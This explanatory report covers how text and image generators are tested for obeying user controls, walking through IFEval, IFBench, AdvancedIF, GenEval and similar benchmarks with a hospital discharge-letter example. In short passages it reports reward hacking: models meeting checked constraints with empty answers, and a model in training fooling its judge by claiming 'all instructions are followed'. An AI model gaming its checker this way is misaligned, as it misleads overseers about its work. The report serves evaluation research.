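# Testing whether text and image generators follow user controls reliably, with applications in healthcare, education and customer service

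## What controllability and reliability mean, and the parts of a test

A generative model is a program that produces new text or pictures in response to a request. Its controllability is how well a person can get an output with the properties they asked for, such as a one-page letter or a picture with exactly four chairs. Its reliability is how well results hold up over many attempts and across the conditions in which people will use the model. Both matter to a hospital, school or airline that wants to show a model's output to the public. Testing them takes several separate measurements, because an output can meet every stated requirement and still be useless, or be excellent but ignore the request.

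The same request can also give different outputs, so one good output is fairly weak evidence about the next one. A text generator, or large language model, writes one small piece of text at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one, usually with some randomness. Most image generators start from random noise and turn it, step by step, into a picture that fits the request. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user who wants a particular picture typically won't know which seed would produce it.

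### Obeying a request and answering it well

A *control* is a requirement that a user or operator places on an output. It can be an instruction, a number, a rule, or a guide image such as a sketch of the layout. Some controls are *constraints*, such as "under 150 words", which an output either satisfies or violates. The *control success rate* is the share of outputs that satisfy the requested control. *Response quality* is how well an output does the underlying task, regardless of whether it obeys the added controls.

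Suppose a hospital wants a model to write take-home instructions for patients. It asks for a sixth-grade reading level (roughly that of an American eleven-year-old), fewer than 150 words, and the correct dose of the new medicine. In a similar real case, Stanford (2026) reported on a pilot at its own hospital in which a model drafted discharge summaries. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* notes that the American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade reading level for patient materials. MIMS's *Discharge instructions are hard to read* (2025) reported that 81% of standard English discharge documents in the widely used Epic records system were above that level.

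Reading level sounds like a matter of judgement, but there are formulas for it. The usual one is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, used to test 25 language models on health questions:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Long sentences and long words push the grade up. Nothing else affects it. Say the hospital accepts any score below 7. Here is an invented output for a patient whose doctor has prescribed 5 mg of warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, every evening:

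> You came to the hospital with a blood clot in your leg. You are now well enough to go home. Take one 5 mg tablet of warfarin every evening at six o'clock. If you forget a tablet, take it later the same evening, but never take two tablets the next day. Visit the clinic on Monday morning for a blood test, because your doctor may need to adjust the dose. Walking for ten minutes several times a day will help your leg recover. Wear your support stockings until your next appointment.

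That is 91 words at about grade 5.8, with the right dose, so all three constraints hold. But warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, and the text never mentions it. Now take a second output, which has the same seven sentences and then goes on:

> Warfarin makes your blood slower to clot, so you may bleed more easily. Go to the emergency room at once if you hit your head, if you pass black or bloody stools, or if a cut keeps bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. Do not take aspirin or ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees. Ask the clinic before you start any new medicine. Call an ambulance if you have chest pain or trouble breathing.

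This version is 165 words long and reads at about grade 6.2. It is a much better text to send home, but it breaks the word limit. A test that checks only the three constraints gives the first output three out of three and this one two out of three, even though this one is better for the patient.

A sensible hospital would ask for the warning, and that would fix this case, but nobody can write down in advance everything a good answer must contain for every patient. The demands don't conflict, since cutting the two sentences about walking and stockings from the longer text leaves 144 words, including the warning. So a good output exists, and the open question is whether the hospital can get the model to write it by asking. Vafa and colleagues distinguish what a model can produce from what a user can steer it to produce, and observe that either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model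 that could produce only one output would be perfectly steerable but of little use.

Real systems show the same split. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) scored constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. They found that leading models can get full marks for constraint satisfaction with answers of little substance, and that quality falls when constraints are added. Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*. They had ChatGPT explain 200 childhood conditions and symptoms, using 36 different prompts for each. Three of the prompts asked for a sixth-grade level, but their median results were between grade 8.2 and grade 12.0 (averaging four readability formulas), at roughly 290 to 355 words. The content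 was mostly sound, though. Medical professors reviewed the 800 outputs that the team selected for use and changed no words in about 95% of them. Those outputs were the nearest to the team's target grades, so the 95% figure doesn't cover the ones that missed.

A model can also be reliable, at least in the narrow sense of being consistent, and still fail its task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, and score outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)². A task that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time, so a model that leaves out the bleeding warning on every run counts as perfectly consistent. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

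Consistency is only one of their four dimensions. The others are robustness (whether performance survives a reworded request or a faulty tool), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (whether harm is limited when something goes wrong). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability more strictly, as engineers do for machines: a reliable system does its intended job dependably, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A hospital needs this stricter definition, under which the model that always omits the warning is unreliable if its specified job includes giving the warning.

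### The parts of a test

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes control in a way that covers both text and images. A dialogue starts from a context $x_0$, and the model turns that context and the user's inputs $u$ into an output $x_t$. A function $h$ then measures the output, giving a value $y_t = h(x_t)$, such as the number of words in a text or cars in a picture. Control succeeds if that value falls within the set the user wanted. For the hospital's length limit, $h$ counts words and the wanted set is every number below 150. A working test also needs a rule for combining several such measurements and a statement of what the result shows.

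The *requests* are the instructions whose effect the test measures, and their wording can change the results considerably. In the study by Amin and colleagues, the median of grade 12.0 came from a prompt in which the writer posed as a sixth grader. Telling the model that it was a health literacy tool lowered the median to 8.2. A hospital that tried only one of these prompts would judge the model differently depending on which one it chose.

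*Starting contexts* are what the model is given before the request arrives, including the patient's record, any earlier conversation, and the system prompt, which holds the product operator's standing instructions. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as discharge educators on 320 cases drawn from real hospital notes, twenty for each of 16 diagnosis groups. A second model played the patient, with an assigned personality, education, health literacy and memory, and answered questions about the care plan after the conversation. With GPT-5.5 as the educator, neutral patients scored 0.80 out of 1 and distrustful ones 0.53, a gap that a test on neutral patients alone would have missed.

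Another part of a test is the *model settings*, which are the version, the degree of randomness, the seed for an image, and how much reasoning the model does before it answers. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which constraints accumulate over a conversation, found that more reasoning consistently improved instruction following. A score therefore applies only to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues recommend that the operator retest the affected parts whenever the prompt, the policy, the model or a tool changes.

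The *checker* is whatever decides whether an output satisfies a control. There are four kinds:

- A program applies a fixed rule, such as counting words or computing the reading grade.
- A classifier or detector is a trained model with one narrow job, for instance labelling a text as toxic or finding the tablets in a picture.
- A judge model is a language or vision-language model that assesses the output against written criteria.
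- A person reads the text or looks at the picture, preferably someone who knows the subject.

Most serious tests combine these scoring methods. Jang and colleagues computed reading grade with a program, scored coverage of the discharge topics with a judge model, and had physicians check the judge. On coverage, agreement was 0.60 between judge and physician and 0.69 between two physicians, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the hospital also wanted a drawing of one tablet beside a clock showing six, a detector could count the tablets, but checking the clock would probably take a judge model or a person.

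Every kind of checker makes scoring errors. A program that searches the text for "5 mg" will pass "2.5 mg", which is half the dose. Two correct programs can also give different results. The Flesch–Kincaid formula rated 81% of the Epic documents as too hard, but another readability formula, the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, rated 100% of them as too hard.

The *combining rule* turns several verdicts into one score. It might take the average, or it might demand that everything hold at once. A registered trial of AI-written discharge summaries, which MedPath's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* lists, takes the stricter course. A summary counts as a positive outcome only if it describes the main diagnosis and hospital treatment simply and also has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of at least 6 and below 8. Neither condition concerns warnings.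 (The shorter warfarin text would miss the band, oddly enough, for being too easy to read.)

The choice of scoring rule can change how reliable the same outputs appear. On the *ComplexIF* tasks that programs can check, the pass rate for individual constraints stays between 33.4% and 40.1% however many constraints a task has. But the share of tasks in which every constraint is met drops sharply as constraints are added. For most models, the share at three constraints is only about a third of the share at one.

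Averaging across different kinds of score hides even more. Jang and colleagues report conversation quality and topic coverage separately, and the two differ widely. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 5.00 for clinical relevance but covered only about 70% of the discharge topics by weight, the best of eight models. As with the shorter warfarin text, though on a larger scale, the output was fluent and clinically reasonable but incomplete. Some of the missing 30% comes from the checklist itself. One item checks whether the educator discussed the procedures done in hospital, and it counts against the model even when the patient had none. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that similar wording lowers scores on the items about care after discharge.

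The last part of a test is the *claim*, the statement someone wants to make based on the score. NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges in draft guidance that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to specify both the intended use of the measurements and the ability they are meant to capture. Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence.

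Suppose the hospital's three constraints hold in 97% of a thousand test records. That is evidence that this configuration usually writes short, plain text with the right dose for records like these. It doesn't show that the text is safe to send home, because the test didn't check for the warning. Jang and colleagues treat a good score on their benchmark as grounds for trying a model with human evaluators, not as evidence that it is ready to teach patients.

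### What a safety-critical setting changes

A setting is safety-critical if a failure in it can injure someone. Tests in these settings have the same parts, but counting failures is not enough, because a text one word over a 150-word limit and a text that gives ten times the correct dose each count as one failure.

An average score can hide rare failures. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), each of three models wrote 120 exercise plans, and a plan earned a point for each of four safety elements it contained. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.93 out of 4, yet seven of its 120 plans had no warning. Perhaps most of those seven would have done no harm, but the near-perfect average gives a clinician no reason to check them. This is one reason some tests also report pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task.

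Weighting failures by severity helps, but only up to a point. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and the worst kind counts 1. A model that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of a hundred therefore scores 0.99, the same as a model that commits one of the worst kind in one task out of a hundred. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because averaging hides rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Older industries set numerical limits of this kind. In aviation, they note, the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

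Medical studies have started to grade errors by harm. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* sorted 25 answers from each of three models into correct, incomplete, incorrect and potentially harmful. ChatGPT had no answers rated incorrect, while Claude had one and Gemini had four, but ChatGPT had two rated potentially harmful and the others had one each. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that a model with fewer incorrect answers may have more potentially harmful ones. Reyes (2026), in *SafeDischarge*, summarises studies of AI-written discharge summaries in which omissions outnumber inventions and most errors have little potential for harm. But inventions were about three times as likely as omissions to be major.

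In a hospital, an unclear or inaccurate text can lead directly to injury. Patients often misunderstand their medicines and warning signs when they go home, and *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* cites research that links poor understanding to medication errors and readmissions. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* reports that up to 18% of the discharge materials from earlier models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies, but that newer models have reduced the risk.

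The term "safety-critical" fits healthcare fully, but customer service and education only in part. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Such errors are serious because people lose money or rights, but a refund or a court can often put them right. Some customer service is an exception, such as a helpline for gas boilers, where wrong advice could be dangerous. In education, the typical harm is that a pupil learns something false or gets a text that is too hard to read, and a teacher has some chance of catching the problem.

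## Testing whether text obeys written constraints

In most tests of whether a language model obeys written instructions, a researcher adds one or more constraints to an ordinary request, sends it to the model and checks the text that comes back. The easiest constraints to check are those that a short program can verify, such as a word limit. The best-known test, IFEval, uses only constraints of this kind. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built it at Google from 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, and described it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*.

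### How a program marks an answer

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and adds that the answer must have fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. A program then inspects the response. In Python, the whole check could be this short:

```
def obeys(response):
    return len(response.split()) < 487
```

A function can test whether a response meets a word-count constraint by splitting the text at the spaces and counting the pieces. It doesn't check accuracy, so a response that names the wrong person can still pass.

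The other types of constraint include using a keyword a set number of times, writing in a given language, avoiding commas and ending with an exact phrase. Many have a blank for a number or a word, so "450 to 500 words" and "350 to 400 words" are two versions of one type.

Adding constraints at random can produce nonsensical requests, such as one for five paragraphs in under 20 words. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random constraints to each request. They used a language model to find the illogical combinations and reword the remaining prompts, then edited every prompt by hand. Without the rewording, a model might do well by recognising one familiar phrasing.

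Programs are also very literal. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type become part of the text, and an exact comparison fails. So Zhou and colleagues report two scores. *Strict* checking runs the program on the response as it stands. *Loose* checking runs it on eight versions of the response and accepts any success:

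$$\text{loose}(r) = \text{strict}(T_1(r)) \;\text{or}\; \text{strict}(T_2(r)) \;\text{or}\; \dots \;\text{or}\; \text{strict}(T_8(r))$$

The three basic edits remove the bold and italic marks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Applying every combination of these edits, including none, gives the eight versions.

Loose checking can make the opposite mistake and pass text that breaks a constraint. For example, a 155-word text can pass a 150-word limit because the program has dropped its first line. In the original results, switching from strict to loose checking raised GPT-4's score from 76.9% of prompts to 79.3%, and that of Google's PaLM 2 Small from 43.1% to 47.0%. If the output goes straight to a patient or a customer, strict checking is usually the better guide to length, since the reader sees the first line too. Loose checking is fairer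 for bold type that displays properly, since the formatting is harmless.

### New constraints and lower scores

IFEval no longer separates good models from very good ones. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, at 95%. Models may have become better at following instructions in general, or only at following the 25 types that IFEval tests.

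Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue for the second. They point out that developers openly train for the test. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, a large model, describes making training data by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. To test models on unfamiliar constraints, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. The requests come from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The new constraints include keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, making each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before, and using only words whose length is a prime number.

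Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

That gap could exist without overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult constraints, and even a model with no special training on IFEval would presumably do worse on prime-length words than on a ban on commas. One of their training experiments gives better evidence of overfitting. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers from the test, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test. A model that had learned to count sentences should do equally well with either range.

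A model's score can also depend on when it receives the constraint. In a second version of IFBench, the model answers the request first, then receives the constraint and has to rewrite its answer to meet it. One model that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on single requests scored 45.9% when the constraint came with the request and 71.7% when it came afterwards.

IFBench scores have since risen quickly. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench* leaderboard in June 2026, Grok 4.3 led with 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 had 82.9% each. The score carries some weight commercially: Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, notes that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, includes it in the index it uses to rank models overall. But the 58 types are now public too, and Pyatkin and colleagues released 29 similar types for training along with them. Some of the rise may therefore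 be the old problem again. (Copies of the test also differ slightly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page lists 294 items, six fewer than the original.)

### From single verdicts to one score

When prompts contain several constraints, a model's results can be combined into a *per-constraint* score, the share of all constraints it satisfies, or a *per-prompt* score, the share of prompts on which it satisfies every constraint. GPT-4's first strict results on IFEval were 83.6% per constraint and 76.9% per prompt.

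The difference can be much larger when prompts have more constraints. Suppose each prompt has ten, and a model satisfies each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that missing one constraint makes missing another neither more nor less likely, the share of fully correct prompts is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a generator meets each of ten constraints on 95% of prompts, the share of prompts that are fully correct can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures fall on the same 5% of prompts, and 50% if no two failures share a prompt, because each constraint then fails on a different 5%.

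To find out where real models fall, it helps to have a test that adds constraints one at a time. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, did this with 820 instructions at five levels. A request for five film recommendations becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added constraints. Programs mark the tasks with definite answers and a judge model marks the open-ended ones. Write $s_{ij} = 1$ if the output for instruction $i$ satisfies constraint $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $m$ instructions with $n$ constraints each, the *hard satisfaction rate* (HSR) and *soft satisfaction rate* (SSR) are

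$$\text{HSR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so HSR is the per-prompt score and SSR the per-constraint score. Here are GPT-4's results from 2023, with a last column that raises SSR to the power *n* to show what independent failures would give:

| Constraints | SSR | HSR | HSR if failures were independent |
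|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 75.3% | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 73.9% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 61.9% | 19.8% |

The failures clearly cluster. Some requests are harder than others, and on tasks with a single right answer, one mistake probably breaks several constraints at once. More recent results show weaker clustering. Yoon and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-4B on prompts with about seven criteria each. It met 77.8% of the criteria and passed 41.1% of the prompts. If failures were independent, it would have passed roughly 15%. Multiplying per-constraint scores is therefore a poor substitute for counting fully correct outputs.

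Jiang and colleagues add a third measure, *consistent satisfaction levels* (CSL). For each starting request, it counts how many levels in a row the model passes, beginning at level 1, and then it averages over the requests:

$$\text{CSL} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} \max\{\,l : \text{the model passes levels } 1, \dots, l \text{ of request } i\,\}$$

Here $g$ is the number of starting requests, and a request that fails at level 1 counts as zero. A model that passes levels 1 and 2, fails level 3 and passes 4 and 5 gets a 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 and the best open model 2.4. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 can follow at most about three constraints. That seems too strong, because when GPT-4 failed at one level, it went on to fail at higher levels only 42.2% of the time.

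The choice of scoring rule can change which model comes first. On the hard part of *CFBench* (2024), a Chinese test, DeepSeek-V3 satisfied more constraints than o1-preview (83.1% against 81.4%) but met every constraint on slightly fewer prompts (46.0% against 46.2%). *CFBench* also has a rule that allows for priorities. An output that meets all the primary requirements scores 0.5 plus half its average on the secondary ones. To pass, it must score above 0.8, which means meeting more than 60% of the secondary requirements. This threshold reflects what users said they would tolerate. A hospital could make the dose a primary requirement and the word limit a secondary one. If any single violation makes an output unusable, the per-prompt score is the most relevant, and the per-constraint scores are mainly useful for finding out what went wrong.

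### Constraints that code cannot check

Researchers can't write a short program to check whether a reply is funny or respects something the user said six messages ago. For requirements like these, they write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one task, and a judge model or a person marks each criterion as met or unmet.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) hired experts to write the 1,645 prompts in *AdvancedIF* and a rubric for each. One group of prompts gives at least six instructions in a single message, another relies on instructions from earlier in a conversation, and a third relies on a system prompt. The model o3-mini judges whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric, and the response passes only if it meets all of them.

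| What the model must follow | Prompts | Average criteria | Average turns | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complex single request | 402 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 86.9% |
| Context carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9% |
| A system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8% |

GPT-5 had the best average, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The carried-over prompts have the fewest criteria but a much lower pass rate than the single requests, which suggests the conversation itself makes them harder.

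All-or-nothing marking is severe because a response that misses one criterion fails just like one that meets none. In an example from the team's training data, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining. The response meets six of the seven criteria but would fail under the benchmark's rule because its headings are only bold.

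He and colleagues kept a prompt only if a model had failed on it, so the pass rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also avoided prompts that test factual knowledge, so a response can pass despite factual errors. The marks depend on the judge, whose verdicts matched those of human experts with an F1 score of 0.72 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false passes and missed ones).

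Rubrics of this kind treat the criteria as a plain list, but many real instructions have conditions. A hospital might want a warning about bleeding only if the patient takes a blood thinner. For *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) sampled 600 instructions from a large Chinese chat service and found that conditional and nested instructions occur mostly in professional use. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions for marking the responses. Some instructions are conditional, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. Others are sequential, such as giving the year of the painting, then its background, then its influence.

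The scoring follows the structure of the instruction. If the model picks the wrong branch of a condition, every question about that branch counts as a "no", however well the model wrote it. If it fails a step in a sequence, the questions about the next step also count as "no". The final score is the share of questions answered "yes".

GPT-4 scored 0.88 on instructions that only list constraints, 0.77 on sequential ones, 0.77 on conditional ones, and 0.63 on the most deeply nested mixtures of the two. Its overall score was 0.80. Wen and colleagues describe this as failing 20% of the instructions, but the score counts questions rather than whole instructions, so GPT-4 probably followed fewer than 80% of the instructions completely. The ranking differed from IFEval's, where Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4.

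A model can follow a conditional instruction correctly by luck. When people wrote instructions with two branches, they made the first branch the correct one about 70% of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would score quite well. Wen and colleagues wrote extra versions to balance the branches. They also ran a stricter test, in which a model gets credit only if it handles every version of the same conditional instruction. In the hospital's case, it would have to include the warning for the patient on warfarin and omit it for the patient who isn't. GPT-4 passed this stricter test on 14.9% of the groups of instructions with nested conditions. That result is from 2024, but the method is still useful because a model that adds the warning to every letter would otherwise pass half the time.

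Asking a model to think first may not fix this. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary chat models told to reason step by step mostly paraphrased the instruction without working out which parts applied, and sometimes did worse. Models trained to reason can benefit from it. On AdvancedIF, cutting Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning to a minimum lowered its average from 63.8% to 58.2%.

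Constraints can also apply to only part of a text. A discharge letter may need a table for the medicines and plain sentences everywhere else, and a program that searches the whole letter for a table can't tell whether the table is in the right place. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, test this with 784 document-drafting tasks. Most tasks come with an outline, and each constraint applies to only one section. Code checks constraints such as language and word count, and a judge model checks whether the section contains the required content. Following the outline makes up 10% of the score and everything else 90%.

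The strongest models do well on these tasks, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.96 and Kimi K3 0.95. Goldstein and colleagues also included tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole document. These tasks have roughly a tenth as many constraints, yet GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 and Kimi K3 to 0.84, probably because a single slip anywhere can break a constraint on the whole document. GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the nine main models, improved from 0.59 to 0.71, so the number of constraints is at best a rough guide to difficulty.

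Even when the number of constraints in a section stayed the same, adding more elsewhere lowered that section's score by about 1.5% per step for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

LIFT's scores are averages, so they look higher than all-or-nothing scores would. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on the long documents with the most constraints. At that rate, a document with 80 constraints, the benchmark's maximum, would miss about seven. The tasks contain no conditions, sequences or conversation, and nothing checks whether a task's constraints are compatible. In the sample task, for example, a section on the history of ice hockey championships must be in German but also contain the English word "tournament" three times.

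### Programs or rubrics

Programs give the same result every time, cost almost nothing to run and let anyone repeat the test. They also do better than judge models on questions that a fixed rule can settle, such as those about length or keywords. On ComplexBench questions of this kind, a combination of rules and a judge model matched human judgments 95% of the time, against 82% for the judge model alone. Only 17% of the questions in that sample could be settled by a fixed rule. The rest needed a judge model, which matched human judgments 86% of the time.

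A test made only of program-checked constraints leaves out most of what people ask for, and training on them may not help with the rest. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model on the constraints released with IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, but its AdvancedIF score fell from 39% to 37%. Yoon and colleagues showed that a program that checks only the constraint will also pass an answer that ignores the request.

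The other complaint is that the constraints are artificial. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that theirs can seem "unnatural or contrived". An airline, for example, is unlikely to need replies that use only words of prime length. They reply that such constraints test basic skills like counting and copying, and that some of them came from users. That is a reasonable defence when comparing models in general, but it is weaker support for a claim about one product, where the useful constraints are the ones its operator will impose.

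Rubrics can cover the constraints that code can't check, but they require expert time and a judge that makes mistakes. He and colleagues saw a model in training mislead the judge into passing its answers by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed". It makes sense to use code wherever it can check a constraint and a rubric for the rest, and to report the two scores separately so that the judge's errors don't affect the exact results.

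Judge models can also help remove bad constraints before a test begins. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of constraints in long conversations, tried each candidate constraint on 100 tasks. It kept a constraint only if every judge found it possible to satisfy, not trivial and not a matter of taste in at least 70% of those tasks. A requirement to use the word "tournament" in a German text might pass this filter because a model can satisfy it, so someone who knows the product still has to read the list.

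## Testing whether images match prompts and layout guides

Automatic checks on images need a second trained model to recognise what the picture shows. An image file holds only the colours of its pixels, so a short program can't count the cups in a picture the way it can count the words in a text.

The prompt "three red cups left of a blue plate" sets a number, two colours and a position. If an image generator draws only two red cups to the left of a blue plate, a good checker should fail the image and, ideally, report that a cup is missing.

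### Five ways to check one prompt

CLIPScore, the oldest of the five, measures how similar a picture is to a text. It relies on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and captions on the web. CLIP turns any picture into a list of 512 numbers and any text into another list of the same length. If a text fits a picture, the two lists, treated as arrows, point in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the angle between them into a score:

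$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here $c$ is the list of numbers representing the text, and $v$ is the list representing the image. The observed cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to the range from 0 to 1.

The score was designed for judging captions of photographs, and it is good at detecting a wrong object. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it rated the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. It is less reliable for numbers and positions. The two-cup picture has the right objects in the right colours, so it might score 0.78 where a correct picture scores 0.80 (both figures are invented). Nobody could tell from either number that a cup is missing, and there is no obvious pass mark.

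*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces the single similarity score with separate checks on each object. An object detector draws a box around everything it recognises and gives each box a label and a confidence. To count cups, GenEval counts the "cup" boxes with a confidence above 0.9. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose among colour names. To check a position, it compares the centres of the boxes. A picture must pass every check, and GenEval reports why a picture failed, such as two cups where the prompt wanted three.

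GenEval's 553 prompts are simpler than the one about cups. They follow six templates, such as a given number of one object or two objects in a given position, and never combine number, colour and position. The detector recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. These include cups and bowls but not plates, so GenEval would fail every picture for this prompt, including the correct ones. Changing the plate to a bowl would fix that, but the detector can still draw one box around overlapping cups, and it can make mistakes on clip art.

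Even so, GenEval did well at first. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images. GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgements 83% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore matched the annotators 80% of the time when its pass mark was set to the best possible value for each type of prompt. It was slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours, but 22 percentage points worse on counting.

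A way round the detector's fixed list is to put questions to a vision-language model, which can answer in words about almost any object. Yushi Hu and colleagues did this in TIFA, also in 2023. A language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, a vision model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{\text{answers that match}}{\text{questions}}$$

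Here are six questions for the cups, with invented answers for the two-cup picture and for another picture that has three red cups on a blue tablecloth and no plate:

| Question | Expected | Two-cup picture | Picture with no plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cups? | yes | yes | yes |
| How many cups are there? | three | **two** | three |
| What colour are the cups? | red | red | red |
| Is there a plate? | yes | yes | **no** |
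| What colour is the plate? | blue | blue | blue |
| Are the cups left of the plate? | yes | yes | **no** |

The two-cup picture scores 5 out of 6, a high mark for a picture that doesn't meet the request. It could even get full marks if the language model generated no question about the number of cups. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *GenEval 2* that incomplete questions are a problem for TIFA on complicated prompts.

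The picture with no plate scores 4 out of 6, but one of those points is undeserved because the vision model gave the tablecloth's colour as the colour of the missing plate. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Jaemin Cho and colleagues introduced later in 2023, deals with this by making some questions depend on others. The plate's colour and position count only if there is a plate, so the score drops to 3 out of 6. ComplexBench's rule for sequences of instructions works in the same way. The drawback is that if the vision model overlooks the plate in a correct picture, the picture loses three points for that one mistake.

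VQAScore, from Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues in 2024, needs only one question. It asks a vision-language model whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image, "Does this image show three red cups left of a blue plate?"})$$

No language model has to write the questions, so no question can be left out. The score also reflects uncertainty, for instance when one cup half hides another. But like CLIPScore, it comes without an explanation, and *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can miss errors in a small part of the picture, which could easily include a missing cup.

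### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

GenEval became one of the standard tests for image models, but its detector stayed the same while the pictures changed. Kamath and colleagues checked whether its scores still held. They ran eight models on all 553 prompts, six of them a second time with longer, rewritten prompts, and had three people judge every image, which made more than 23,000 judgements. These are some of the results without rewriting:

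| Model | GenEval's score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

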